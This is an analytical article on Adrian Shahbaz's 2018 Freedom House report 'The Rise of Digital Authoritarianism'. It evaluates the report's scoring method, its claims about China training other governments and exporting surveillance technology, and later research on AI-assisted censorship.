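# "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism": Adrian Shahbaz's 2018 Report on Internet Freedom

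## The report and how it measured a global decline

*The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (2018), by Adrian Shahbaz, is the lead essay of *Freedom on the Net 2018*, part of a yearly survey of online rights published by Freedom House. Freedom House is a US nonprofit, founded in 1941, that monitors democracy and human rights and campaigns for them. Shahbaz was its research director for technology and democracy. The booklet is dated October 2018 but came out on 1 November, the same day Lever reported its findings in *Chinese-style 'digital authoritarianism' grows globally* (2018).

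Shahbaz argued that the internet was growing less free around the world and that this was harming democracy. He wrote that China was spreading its system of censorship and surveillance by training foreign officials and supplying technology. He also argued that governments were using alarm over "fake news" and leaked personal data as a pretext for tighter control. The booklet ends with 17 recommendations: six for policymakers, seven for companies and four for civil society.

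Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) lists the donors: the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, the Dutch foreign ministry, the New York Community Trust, Google, the Internet Society and Oath, the company that then owned Yahoo and AOL. In a disclaimer, Freedom House takes sole responsibility for the content. The funding still raises a concern about bias, because the State Department helped pay for a report that presents China as the main offender, and two technology companies helped pay for one that advises technology companies. The essay does not appear to favour either. Shahbaz criticised the US Congress for renewing a surveillance law without reform, and he praised Google employees who demanded answers about a censored search service for China. But his claim of a worldwide decline rests on scores, and bias would be harder to spot in a scoring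 system than in prose.

### What "digital authoritarianism" meant

Shahbaz did not formally define digital authoritarianism. He wrote that a group of countries was moving toward it by adopting China's combination of heavy censorship and automated surveillance. He used the term almost as another name for the China model, in which a government targets its own citizens.

*Exporting Digital Authoritarianism*, a 2019 Brookings Institution paper by Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, defined digital authoritarianism as the use of digital information technology by authoritarian regimes to surveil, repress and manipulate populations at home and abroad. This definition includes Russian disinformation aimed at foreign voters, which Shahbaz discussed but did not treat as central. It excludes elected governments, so it does not fit some of his examples, such as India's internet shutdowns and the Philippine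 president's attacks on a news site, which come from countries with competitive elections. A workable definition for testing his argument is the use of digital technology by any government to censor, watch and manipulate people so as to keep political control.

Freedom House does not score that directly. It scores internet freedom, which is broader.

### From 21 questions to a score

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* covers 65 countries, home to 87 percent of the world's internet users, and assesses events from June 2017 to May 2018. More than 70 analysts contributed. They answered 21 questions about each country and gave points for each answer. In the 2018 edition, totals ranged from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). A total of 0 to 30 made a country Free, 31 to 60 Partly Free, and 61 to 100 Not Free.

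The questions fall into three categories, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018) gives the maximum score for each question. Website blocking and arrests for online speech can each account for up to six points, self-censorship for up to four, and cyberattacks for up to three. Each question has sub-questions that guide the analyst but carry no fixed number of points.

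Freedom House engaged at least one researcher or organisation per country to draft the scores and a narrative report. These analysts then attended a review meeting for their region, where participants criticised and adjusted one another's drafts. Staff did a final review of all the scores to keep them comparable. For 23 of the 65 countries, including China, Russia, Egypt and the Philippines, the analysts asked to stay anonymous. That is sensible for someone who lives in Egypt, but it leaves outsiders unable to assess the people who chose the scores.

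Nine of the 100 points cover poor infrastructure and the cost or reach of internet access, which have little to do with repression as such. Freedom House counts points against a country with unreliable electricity and expensive data, whatever its government intends. A bad total is therefore evidence of low internet freedom in Freedom House's broad sense, but only partly evidence of digital authoritarianism.

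The Philippines and Kenya, both near the cut-off between Free and Partly Free, moved from Free in 2017 to Partly Free in 2018. The earlier Philippine score comes from Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2017* (2017). The 2017 country report on Freedom House's *Kenya* page now shows category scores on a reversed scale, where higher is better (18 of 25, 28 of 35 and 25 of 40), so the table converts them back to the original scale.

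| | Maximum | Philippines | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access, 2017 (5 questions) | 25 | 9 | 7 |
| Limits on content, 2017 (8 questions) | 35 | 6 | 7 |
| Violations of user rights, 2017 (8 questions) | 40 | 13 | 15 |
| **Total, 2017** | 100 | 28 | 29 |
| **Total, 2018** | 100 | 31 | 32 |

The Philippines and Kenya each worsened by three points, to 31 and 32, and moved from Free to Partly Free. The Philippines would have stayed Free if an analyst had scored it one point lower on a single question. Kenya received the same label as Azerbaijan, which scored 60.

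Both downgrades reflected real events. In the Philippines, Freedom House cited manipulated content, cyberattacks on news organisations and an official attempt to close a critical news site. In Kenya, it cited disinformation around the August 2017 election and a new cybercrime law with prison terms for false information, parts of which were already on hold after bloggers challenged it in court. Conditions probably did worsen in both countries, but the change of status, which makes the headlines, adds very little information to the three-point change in score.

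### "The eighth consecutive year"

Shahbaz wrote that global internet freedom had declined for the eighth year in a row. The claim refers to a count of countries, not a world average. The press release, which Rozenberg Quarterly's *Freedom On The Net 2018* (2018) reprints, is more exact: "Declines outnumber gains for the eighth consecutive year." In 2018, scores got worse in 26 of the 65 countries, improved in 19 and stayed the same in 20, so a majority of 39 countries held steady or improved.

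This count ignores the size of each change. The United States was among the 26 countries that declined, though its score worsened by only one point, from 21 to 22 (The Washington Times, 2018). Freedom House noted in its chart caption that most of the gains were minor. Most of the declines were minor too. Freedom House listed the seven largest, with Egypt and Sri Lanka ahead of Cambodia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Venezuela. Kenya and the Philippines each got worse by three points, so the 19 declining countries not listed got worse by three at most.

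Each country also counts equally regardless of population, so Estonia, with 1.2 million internet users, has the same weight as China, with 742 million. Small setbacks in three small countries would outweigh a large improvement in India.

Freedom House (2019) said it chose countries that had many internet users, mattered in their region or the world, or had distinctive internet policies. The countries are not a random sample of the world, and the criteria may favour places where something is happening, though they are a reasonable way to pick countries worth reading about. According to Wikipedia's *Freedom on the Net* article, the survey grew from 15 countries in 2009 to 37 in 2011, 47 in 2012, 60 in 2013 and 65 from 2014. The eight-year run of declines starts with the 2011 edition, when at most 15 countries had earlier scores for comparison.

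The 2018 result alone is weak evidence of a global decline. If each of the 45 countries whose scores changed that year had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would still have been a nearly one in five chance of 26 or more declines. Eight consecutive years of decline are stronger evidence. If a net decline and a net improvement were equally likely each year, a run like that would occur about once in 256 tries.

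The scores from 2014 to 2018, when the number of countries stayed at 65, are better evidence of a decline than the slogan. Egypt's score worsened from 60 to 72, Ukraine's from 33 to 45, Turkey's from 55 to 66, Venezuela's from 56 to 66 and Cambodia's from 47 to 55. These declines are clear without counting one-point changes. The number of Free countries also fell by one in each edition, from 19 to 15.

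The scores cannot show why internet freedom declined. Shahbaz described disinformation, the collection of personal data and the spread of the China model, and wrote that internet freedom had declined "as a result of these trends". But the decline began years before the Chinese training and technology drive that he described as new, and Freedom House itself tied almost half of the 2018 declines to elections.

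None of the 21 questions in 2018 directly scored data localization (laws requiring data about a country's people to be stored on servers in that country), attendance at Chinese seminars or purchases of Chinese equipment. Penalties for false news did affect scores, through the questions on criminal law and prosecutions. The report's claims about China rest on a separate table that Freedom House compiled, which covers a different period, from January 2017 until publication. Those claims could therefore be right even if the index were wrong, and vice versa.

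### Are the ratings biased?

Even without luck or a real decline, the same run of recorded declines would appear if analysts became slightly stricter every year or if news of repression became easier to find. Analysts might also be biased toward or against certain kinds of government.

Political scientists have tested these suspicions on *Freedom in the World*, Freedom House's older index of political rights and civil liberties. Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton, in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy* (2000), compared several judges' ratings of the same countries from 1972 to 1988, using a statistical model to separate what the judges agreed on from each judge's bias. They found that Freedom House tended to underrate Marxist-Leninist states and overrate monarchies in that period. Nils Steiner (2016) tested whether Freedom House favoured US allies by checking whether the gap between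 its scores and those of other democracy indices varied with a country's ties to the United States. He found a substantial bias in favour of allies during the Cold War, but weaker and less consistent evidence of bias after 1989.

The suspicion that raters have become stricter is more recent. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings of democracy with indicators that anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections. These indicators showed little global decline over the previous decade, and Little and Meng suggested that experts' growing pessimism might explain part of the difference. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues from V-Dem, another project that rates democracies, replied that such indicators miss much of backsliding. They also found little sign in their own data that expert raters had become more pessimistic.

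All of this applies only loosely to *Freedom on the Net*. Steiner's result is a reason to be careful when comparing, say, a US ally with China. It is much less of a reason to doubt that Egypt got worse between 2014 and 2018, because a steady bias cancels out when a country is compared with itself. A bias that changed over time would not cancel out, but the internet index is less exposed to this problem because many of its questions concern events that leave a record. Freedom House counted 43 countries in which the authorities had arrested or jailed someone for political or social content online, and 13 in which they had deliberately disrupted networks. Other researchers can check these counts. Self-censorship and the diversity of online news require more judgement, so a change in the analysts' mood could be mistaken for a change in actual conditions.

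### The series since 2018

Freedom House reversed its scale in the 2019 edition, making 100 the best score. Readers comparing 2018 scores with later ones therefore need to subtract the 2018 figures from 100. China's 88 becomes 12, and the United States' 22 becomes 78.

The method changed more in 2025. That year's edition covered 72 countries and reported a 15th consecutive decline, but Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes a reduced procedure. Staff did the research and scoring themselves, consulting independent experts on the scores for a majority of countries and on the written summaries for only some. Freedom House no longer used full reports from outside authors or held regional meetings where those authors argued over the drafts. It gave "budget constraints" as the reason and named no donor. The US government cancelled most of its foreign-aid programmes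 that year, and the State Department had headed the list of donors in 2018.

The 2026 edition is smaller still, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries. It gave no reason, though the notice about the pause ends with a request for donations. It chose the remaining 38 countries to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of internet control. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reported a 16th consecutive decline in global internet freedom. Between June 2025 and May 2026, internet freedom declined in 16 of the 38 countries and improved in 8.

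The share of countries in decline was 42 percent, compared with 40 percent in 2018. The share with gains fell from 29 percent to 21 percent. Neither change supports a strong conclusion, because the two sets of countries are so different.

The share of internet users who live in Free countries is even more misleading to compare across years. Freedom House put it at 20 percent of the world's internet users in 2018, and it was 9.1 percent in 2026, according to Hendrix and Jahangir in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026). Some or all of that drop may come from a change in coverage, because Freedom House had just stopped assessing nearly half of its countries. When it stops assessing a Free country, that country's users drop out of the Free group even if nothing has changed for them.

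Comparisons of one country's scores over time are more reliable. The United States had the equivalent of 78 points in 2018 and 73 in 2026, after a three-point drop in the 2025 edition that Vesteinsson linked to restrictions on civic space. But the criteria have changed slightly. For instance, the current checklist includes a sub-question on data localization, so a government can now lose points for a law that the 2018 analysts were not told to consider.

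## The claim that China trains other governments in censorship

Shahbaz's most widely reported claim was that China was teaching other governments to censor and monitor their citizens. For that to be true, China had to have a system worth copying and teach it in its seminars for foreigners. He had much better evidence that China had such a system than that it taught it in the seminars.

### The China model at home

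The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, was the legal core of what Shahbaz called the China model. It put internet policy under a single agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies had to register users under their real names, stop the spread of banned content immediately, and store data about Chinese users inside the country. Hundreds of further directives followed, nearly one every two days.

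*Innovators and Emulators* (Andrzejewski, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2023), a study from the research lab AidData, found that Chinese officials had often censored ad hoc and only later wrote their practices into legislation. China also has advantages that visiting officials can't gain by copying its laws. It has a twenty-year head start, having begun to control the internet before most of its people were online, and its main social media platforms are domestic companies that it can pressure.

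Shahbaz's main example of surveillance was Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities used facial recognition and other tools to monitor the Uighur Muslim minority. He cited evidence that as many as a million Muslims might be in internment camps, many of them because of nonviolent activity online. He wrote that these abuses "foreshadow" the effect of the Social Credit System, a state project to rate citizens' trustworthiness from their behaviour online and offline. He expected China to roll it out fully in 2020.

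That rollout did not happen in the form he described. The government's plan for the system ran from 2014 to 2020 and ended without a national score for citizens. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, found that the system was a fragmented set of records and blacklists aimed more at companies than individuals. In late 2022 the government was still consulting on a draft law to define the system.

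Shahbaz was right about the blacklists. Chinese courts bar people who defy their judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets, and he reported that activists had lost their freedom of movement this way. He also warned that journalists were confusing the state system with Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial service that scored its users from 350 to 950. But he was wrong to treat social credit as the way Xinjiang's methods would reach the rest of China.

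### Seminars for 36 countries

Shahbaz wrote that Chinese officials had held trainings and seminars on "new media or information management" with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries in the survey. His best example was a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management" in November 2017, for officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The visitors toured a company involved in systems for managing public opinion, including tools to monitor negative opinion in real time and a "positive energy public-opinion guidance system". The tour seems to have been a demonstration of how to control what people say.

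His other examples sound more like publicity tours. Philippine media officials and journalists spent two weeks in China in May 2018 learning about "new media development" and "socialist journalism with Chinese characteristics". Senior media staff from Thailand heard about "the Chinese Dream" and the role of new media. Attendance at one three-week seminar for Arab media staff was enough to put Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the list of 36 countries.

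Shahbaz described the seminars inconsistently. On his first page, he wrote that they were about China's "sprawling system of censorship and surveillance", but several pages later he conceded that "it is not always clear what transpires" at them. The second description fits his evidence better. Freedom House relied on Chinese state media articles and government press releases (The World 2018), which are decent evidence that a seminar took place under a given title, but poor evidence of what anyone learned there.

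Counts based on press releases may also miss the most worrying cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese police training abroad mixes ordinary skills, such as drug investigation, with training for forces that protect regimes, including the presidential guard of the Central African Republic. It also found evidence that China may be deliberately hiding the parts that could attract criticism.

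However, the figure of 36 countries is less impressive than it looks. Niva Yau's 2024 study of these programmes for the Atlantic Council, *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, cites Chinese government figures of more than 200,000 trainees in around 7,000 programmes on all subjects between 2013 and 2018. China had run courses for foreign officials since 1998. With that many trainees, Freedom House would be expected to find media seminars attended by people from most of the developing countries it covered. Its count also does not distinguish between a country that sent a few journalists and one that sent the staff of its internet regulator.

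Freedom House listed the 36 countries in a table that also covers Chinese telecom equipment and AI surveillance. Grouping them by their 2018 status gives this:

| Status in 2018 | Countries assessed, excluding China | Countries listed for Chinese seminars |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 15 | 2 (Georgia and South Africa) |
| Partly Free | 30 | 20 |
| Not Free | 19 | 14 |

Countries with less internet freedom were much more likely to be on the list. But most of the Free countries are rich, and China aims its courses at developing countries, so the same pattern would appear even if the courses taught nothing.

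### From seminar to law

Shahbaz pointed to new laws as evidence that the training had consequences. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that "closely mimics" China's. He added that "increased activity by Chinese companies and officials" preceded restrictive laws in Uganda and Tanzania.

Vietnam is the strongest of the three examples. In *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*, Liu I-Chen, a researcher at the British human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, told Noubel that Vietnam had adopted key provisions of the Chinese law: data localization, real-name registration and broad control of content. Liu said it had done so in the name of "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders, and attributed this partly to exchanges between the two governments.

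So Vietnam probably did borrow from China, but it is much less clear that it needed a seminar to do so, since its drafters could have read the Chinese law themselves. Vietnam is also a one-party communist state, and according to Yau the Chinese Communist Party was already holding governance trainings with parties like Vietnam's before it extended them to other kinds of countries. Vietnam had strict internet rules of its own, too. Decree 72, issued in 2013, already required social networks and news sites to keep at least one server in the country.

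Uganda is a weak example because the sources describe telecom equipment and an offer of a security product rather than a course in writing laws. Freedom House's table lists Uganda for telecom equipment but no seminar. The closest thing to training is in Freedom House's *Uganda* report for 2018, which states that the government announced plans for a social media monitoring centre in June 2017 and reportedly asked China for technical help. Unwanted Witness' *Conducting uncensored surveillance on Ugandans by Chinese violates international privacy standards* cites local press reports that the help was to come through a Chinese electronics company, CEIEC, as a "comprehensive cyber security solution".

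The Ugandan measures do not look especially Chinese either. In March 2018 the communications regulator ordered online publishers to get its authorisation and pay $20 a year. Shahbaz himself credited Russia with pioneering this kind of rule, in a 2014 law on blogs. In June 2018 Uganda passed a tax of 200 shillings (about five US cents) a day on the use of apps such as Facebook and WhatsApp. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared censorship tools in seven countries, including China and Russia, and found a social media tax only in Uganda.

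Other researchers later repeated the Ugandan example in firmer terms. Andrzejewski and colleagues wrote that Chinese seminars in Uganda had focused on a "comprehensive cyber-security solution", the same phrase that the local press had used for the company's offer. They cited Freedom House's 2018 report in the same passage, although Freedom House had listed no seminar for Uganda. Their study should not count as independent confirmation that the seminars took place.

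ICTworks' policy brief *PRC Influence on Uganda Digital Rights* (2024) argues more cautiously that China has "arguably inspired" some of Uganda's laws and practices, but calls the evidence of Chinese influence on African legislation "often anecdotal and inconclusive". Uganda had passed its main laws on interception and computer misuse by 2011, and it blocked social media during the 2011 and 2016 elections.

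Tanzania was not among the 65 countries, so it is not in the table and has no Freedom House score. In 2015, before the seminars Shahbaz described, it passed cybersecurity laws resembling China's. This is evidence that governments imitate China and that they can do so without the 2017–18 training drive.

The table also contains counterexamples. The Gambia is listed only for seminars, yet it rose from Not Free to Partly Free after its dictator, Yahya Jammeh, lost power in early 2017. Ethiopia is also listed for seminars, and its new prime minister began easing internet restrictions in April 2018. In both countries, a change of leader mattered far more than the training officials received in China.

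Shahbaz could have made a better argument for his claim from his own data. All seven countries with the largest declines in 2018 are on the seminar list. If attendance were unrelated to decline, the chance of that would be about one in 75. The chance is that low partly because the comparison includes stable, rich countries that China did not invite. Without the countries rated Free, it rises to about one in 16, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

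The timing is also a problem. The Philippine visit that Shahbaz described took place in May 2018, the last month the scores covered, so it cannot explain a decline over the preceding year. Egypt, Cambodia and Venezuela, also among the seven, had been getting worse since 2014. Turkey and Ukraine, two of the five countries with the steepest declines since 2014, are not on the seminar list.

### Headlines and a denial

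Many news outlets led with China. WTOP's *China Expands Its Surveillance Model By Training Other Governments* (2018) reported that countries were turning to Beijing for guidance on online censorship and surveillance. Defense One's *China is Exporting its Cyber Surveillance to African Countries* (2018) said in its summary line that Beijing had trained African officials on its system of censorship. Radio Free Asia's *China Seeks to Export Internet Controls, Expands Surveillance At Home* (2018) quoted Shahbaz's first-page description of the seminars.

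Freedom House encouraged this emphasis. Its president, Michael Abramowitz, and its chairman, Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, wrote a Washington Post opinion piece titled *The Global Threat of China's Digital Authoritarianism*. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that China was the main reason for the worldwide decline, but the scores do not show this.

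China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called the accusations "unprofessional and irresponsible" and said they had "no foundation in fact", but did not elaborate, according to The World. Asia Times reported that he also called the findings "purely fictional". If he meant that the seminars never took place, his denial is not credible, because Freedom House had learned about them from China's own state media and press releases. He would have had a better case if he had disputed what the seminars taught.

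### Chinese promotion or local demand

Jessica Chen Weiss, then a political scientist at Cornell University, made the more serious objection in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (War on the Rocks, 2020). She accepted that China subsidises and sells surveillance technology and that other governments admire its results, but argued that this differs from a dedicated effort to remake other countries in China's image. In her view, demand for the technology and the way governments use it depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. This demand-side explanation holds that repressive technology and laws spread mainly because governments want them.

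The disagreement is partly about what Xi Jinping, China's leader, meant in October 2017 when he offered China's path as "a new option" for countries that want to develop quickly while staying independent. Shahbaz took this as announcing an export drive. Weiss took such language as an attempt to make the world safer for autocracies, including China's, without converting anyone. She noted that China cares more about its economic and security interests abroad than about whether the governments it deals with were fairly elected.

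Weiss cited research by Maria Repnikova, who found that Chinese trainings aim more to show off China's success than to teach foreign officials how to adopt its practices. Weiss added that officials on such trips often have their own projects to advance. She used Tanzania as an example of how little admiration for China can matter. Its president suspended a large port project with Chinese investment because he thought the terms were exploitative.

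Weiss also explained that a proper test would require researchers to compare governments that adopted repressive tools with governments that considered them and declined, and then ask how repressive the adopters would have been anyway. Uganda's government, for example, had already blocked social media at election time, so it might well have imposed new controls in 2018 without any Chinese help.

Yau's study is the best evidence against the milder view of the seminars. She obtained 1,691 files from China's commerce ministry describing 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, with 21,123 participants. She classed about 25 percent of the courses as clearly authoritarian because they explicitly taught practices such as state control of the media, information or the population. She classed another 10 percent as potentially authoritarian, for instance because they covered technology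 that could also be used for surveillance.

Courses on other subjects also had political content. Programmes on beekeeping and bamboo forestry began with a briefing on the Communist Party's guiding principles, and a seminar on port management for central and eastern European countries included sessions on topics such as poverty reduction and China's handling of Covid-19. Most courses also required participants to submit a report on their own country's work in the field and its foreign partners. These reports give China useful intelligence whether or not the courses persuade anyone.

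Yau's findings are good evidence that the trainings involve more than sightseeing and flattery, but they do not confirm Shahbaz's count. Her files cover one ministry's courses, presumably held online during the pandemic, several years after the seminars he described. She devised the categories herself and worked from course descriptions, without access to the lectures. She did not try to measure whether the courses changed anything, and she expected, much as Weiss does, that local interests and politics would largely decide how receptive each government was. A briefing on party doctrine at the start of a beekeeping course also fits Repnikova's finding that the aim is to advertise China's success.

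Research suggests that governments copy laws from several models, not just China. Andrzejewski and colleagues looked for signs of Chinese and Russian influence in Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, Serbia, Turkey and Uganda, using reports by monitoring groups and interviews with 18 experts. The clearest case of copying they found was from Russia, with one expert describing a Nicaraguan law as "basically [a] copy-paste". Another expert linked Turkey's removal of content in the name of "family values" to conservative rhetoric in the United States. They describe their analysis as "purely descriptive—not causal". Many of the shared tools they list, such as blocking websites and arresting journalists, are so common that a government could have come up with them on its own.

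ARTICLE 19 makes a stronger case for direct Chinese influence in Indonesia. According to Liu, Indonesia's cybersecurity agency signed a 2017 agreement with a Chinese counterpart that endorsed "cyber sovereignty" and led to joint training. This training had a named partner and a stated doctrine, and Freedom House could not show both for most of its 36 countries.

Liu's Pakistani example is less convincing. Liu said that Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act reflects core elements of China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law, but Pakistan passed the act in August 2016, three months before China adopted its law. China may still have had some influence, because drafts of its law were already public and Pakistan has amended the act since. But the laws could also be similar because both governments wanted the same powers.

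The present evidence favors the demand-side explanation for the laws, though Shahbaz was right that China actively promotes its way of governing. He recommended that civil society groups monitor their own countries' dealings with China, including official trainings, and that democracies put more diplomatic effort into countering China's "charm offensive". Yau proposed that governments debrief officials returning from Chinese courses and record what the courses tried to teach them. She also advised against putting significant effort into countermeasures until researchers establish which of China's activities work.

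## Chinese surveillance technology, AI and the proposed sanctions

Equipment should be easier to verify than seminars because it leaves more traces. Shahbaz reported that Chinese companies had installed internet and mobile network equipment in at least 38 countries and were supplying AI surveillance in 18 of the 65 countries surveyed. AI surveillance uses artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition, to identify or track people. He named Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk as examples of suppliers and described their customers as governments "that lack respect for human rights".

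That description doesn't fit all of them. The telecom list includes Canada, France and Japan, and the AI list includes Germany and Armenia, both rated Free. Sorting the two lists by status gives this:

| Status in 2018 | Countries assessed, excluding China | Chinese telecom equipment | Chinese AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Partly Free | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Not Free | 19 | 11 | 5 |

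Chinese network equipment was about equally common in Free, Partly Free and Not Free countries, at roughly 60 percent of each group. The figure of 38 countries therefore reflects how well Huawei and its rivals sell and isn't evidence that their customers are repressive. AI surveillance was more common in the less free countries overall, but the Not Free group was less likely to have it than the Partly Free group. Armenia rose from Partly Free to Free in the same edition that listed it as a customer.

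The table also does not support the idea that China delivers training and technology as a package. Of the 18 AI surveillance customers, 9 (50%) had sent people to Chinese seminars, compared with 27 (59%) of the other 46 countries.

### From a camera to a name

A facial recognition system needs cameras, a network and a data centre. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, a 2024 article on Chinese surveillance technology in Zimbabwe, describes how such a system identifies people. Software finds a face in the footage, measures features such as the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, and converts the measurements into a mathematical representation called a face template. It then compares this template with those of known people, for instance from a national identity database. With a fast enough connection, this can happen while the person is still in front of the camera.

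A facial recognition system depends on its database as much as on its cameras. Without a database, the software can match two images of the same face but cannot identify the person. The operator also has to decide how similar two face templates must be to count as a match. A looser threshold finds more of the people the police want but also flags more strangers. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000 will produce 100 false alarms a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers.

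Developers train the software on large sets of labelled faces, and it works less well on kinds of faces that are rare in those sets. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* pointed to tests in which face software from three companies, one of them Chinese, judged gender less accurately for people with darker skin. This is why Shahbaz thought images of millions of African faces would make Chinese companies' products more accurate. Greater accuracy would make the products more attractive to foreign autocrats and more useful to China's own police.

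### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

Shahbaz gave the example of CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe. He wrote that Zimbabwe "will send" biometric data on millions of its people to China to train the company's software, and that citizens had no say in the deal.

CloudWalk announced its agreement with Zimbabwe in April 2018. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* lists a national face database, a financial service network, and security systems at airports, railway stations and bus stations. But it was a "strategic cooperation framework agreement", which is more a statement of plans than an order for equipment. *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018), from the local media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, called the details of the agreements from the president's visit to China that month "sketchy". The details of the CloudWalk agreement had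 come out through a Chinese newspaper, the Global Times.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Travers cites a study that found the arrangement stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* similarly reports that the government demanded better terms after realising what its citizens' data was worth to China, and that Hikvision then made its own offer. However, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* described CloudWalk in 2022 as still moving "step by slow step" toward a database of all registered voters.

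Travers treats the data transfer as confirmed, citing media reports and a letter from MISA Zimbabwe. One of the reports dates from 2018, the year of the agreement, so it offers little evidence of how the plan turned out. Two of the Zimbabwean experts Travers questioned also described the exchange of data for technology, though one added that it had long been "speculation". This evidence doesn't show how many faces CloudWalk received, or whether the data improved its software. Zimbabwe signed the deal and a former presidential adviser said that cameras had arrived, but there is no good evidence that anyone finished the national system Shahbaz described.

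Zimbabwe has been getting the parts of such a system from other suppliers anyway. Hikvision donated facial recognition technology for border posts and airports in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*. In 2021 the government opened a national data centre built with Chinese help, and Huawei has reportedly advised it on digitising identity records.

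A half-built surveillance system can also have some of the effects of a complete one. A human rights lawyer told Travers that proof of surveillance matters less than whether people stay out of politics because they assume someone is watching. Another expert said that the ruling party, ZANU-PF, also uses surveillance against rivals within the party.

### The African Union's computers

Shahbaz's other main case was the headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Addis Ababa, which China built for $200 million, including the computer network. He wrote that, according to AU security staff, their systems had sent confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. The story came from the French newspaper Le Monde, which relied on anonymous sources. Within days, CNN (2018) reported that leaders of both China and the AU denied it. Shahbaz left out the denials, and so did Defense One when it covered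 his findings.

The story is probably still true. According to EBSCO's *Huawei–African Union Controversy (2018)*, other outlets, including the Financial Times, later confirmed it, and the AU hurriedly moved to a new, encrypted system, which would be strange if the report were false. AU leaders also had an obvious diplomatic reason to deny it. Huawei supplied nearly all of the equipment but denies taking part, and nobody has shown that it did.

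A later breach is better documented. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) reported that suspected Chinese hackers had rigged servers in the basement of an AU annex to send out surveillance video from across the site. Japan's computer emergency team had noticed the traffic in January 2020 and warned the AU. China dismissed this report too. In *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE considers it unclear whether the two incidents are linked.

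Both cases are about espionage rather than a government controlling its own people, so they add little to the argument that China exports digital authoritarianism. They are still a good reason to worry about who builds a government's network.

### Shahbaz on AI, in 2018 and 2023

The 2018 essay discusses AI in general only briefly. Shahbaz compared AI to nuclear science and wrote that it will "inevitably fall into the hands of governments" with authoritarian aims. He wrote that democracies would be tempted as well, because AI is useful for everything from e-commerce to national security. He concluded that civil society, journalists and official oversight bodies would have to be constantly vigilant, and that oversight bodies might help stop the transfer of advanced technology to countries like China.

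Calling the spread of AI inevitable is somewhat inconsistent with proposing to block it, though a delay may be worthwhile. The nuclear comparison also understates how hard blocking it would be. Governments can track uranium and enrichment plants, but face-matching software is easy to copy, and the cameras have many ordinary uses.

Shahbaz's example of a company restraining itself was Google. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised not to pursue AI applications, including surveillance tools, that were likely to cause harm or violate human rights. Google dropped its pledge on surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025.

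Five years later, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) argued that AI makes censorship, surveillance and disinformation faster, cheaper and harder to detect. Its focus had moved from Chinese cameras abroad to what governments everywhere were doing at home. In at least 22 of 70 countries (the report's summary gives 21), laws required or pushed social media companies to use automated systems to remove content. India, for example, requires large platforms to scan for copies of material that officials have ordered them to remove. After the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the platforms had to search automatically for other posts sharing it.

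Funk and colleagues argued that this eases the "digital dictator's dilemma", in which a ruler must weigh the benefits of censorship against the public anger it causes. A shutdown affects everyone at once, whereas someone whose post is deleted by a company's software may never learn that the state was behind it.

They also found people using AI-generated text, images or audio to distort political debate in at least 16 countries. Venezuelan state media distributed videos of AI-generated news presenters, made with a tool from the British company Synthesia in breach of its terms of service.

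The 2023 report is more cautious about how much AI had changed than its title suggests. Governments still used old methods that require neither AI nor a Chinese supplier. A record 41 governments blocked websites, and Iranian authorities cut off the internet in 2022 when mass protests overwhelmed their advanced censorship system.

### Who sells and who buys

In *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (2020), Steven Feldstein reported that his survey of 176 countries had found AI surveillance in at least 75. Chinese firms were the leading suppliers worldwide, but they appeared to be the main supplier in only 24 countries. Companies from the United States, France, Germany, Israel and elsewhere also sold a great deal of this technology. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was working on "safe cities", the British arms maker BAE was providing mass surveillance systems and Japan's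 NEC was selling facial recognition cameras.

Feldstein divided digital repression into six techniques, including censorship, internet shutdowns and the arrest of users, and judged that China had outsized influence abroad only in surveillance. For hacking tools, he cited a 2016 count by Privacy International in which over 87 percent of 528 companies were based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. He also warned that his figures show which governments have the technology, not which ones abuse it.

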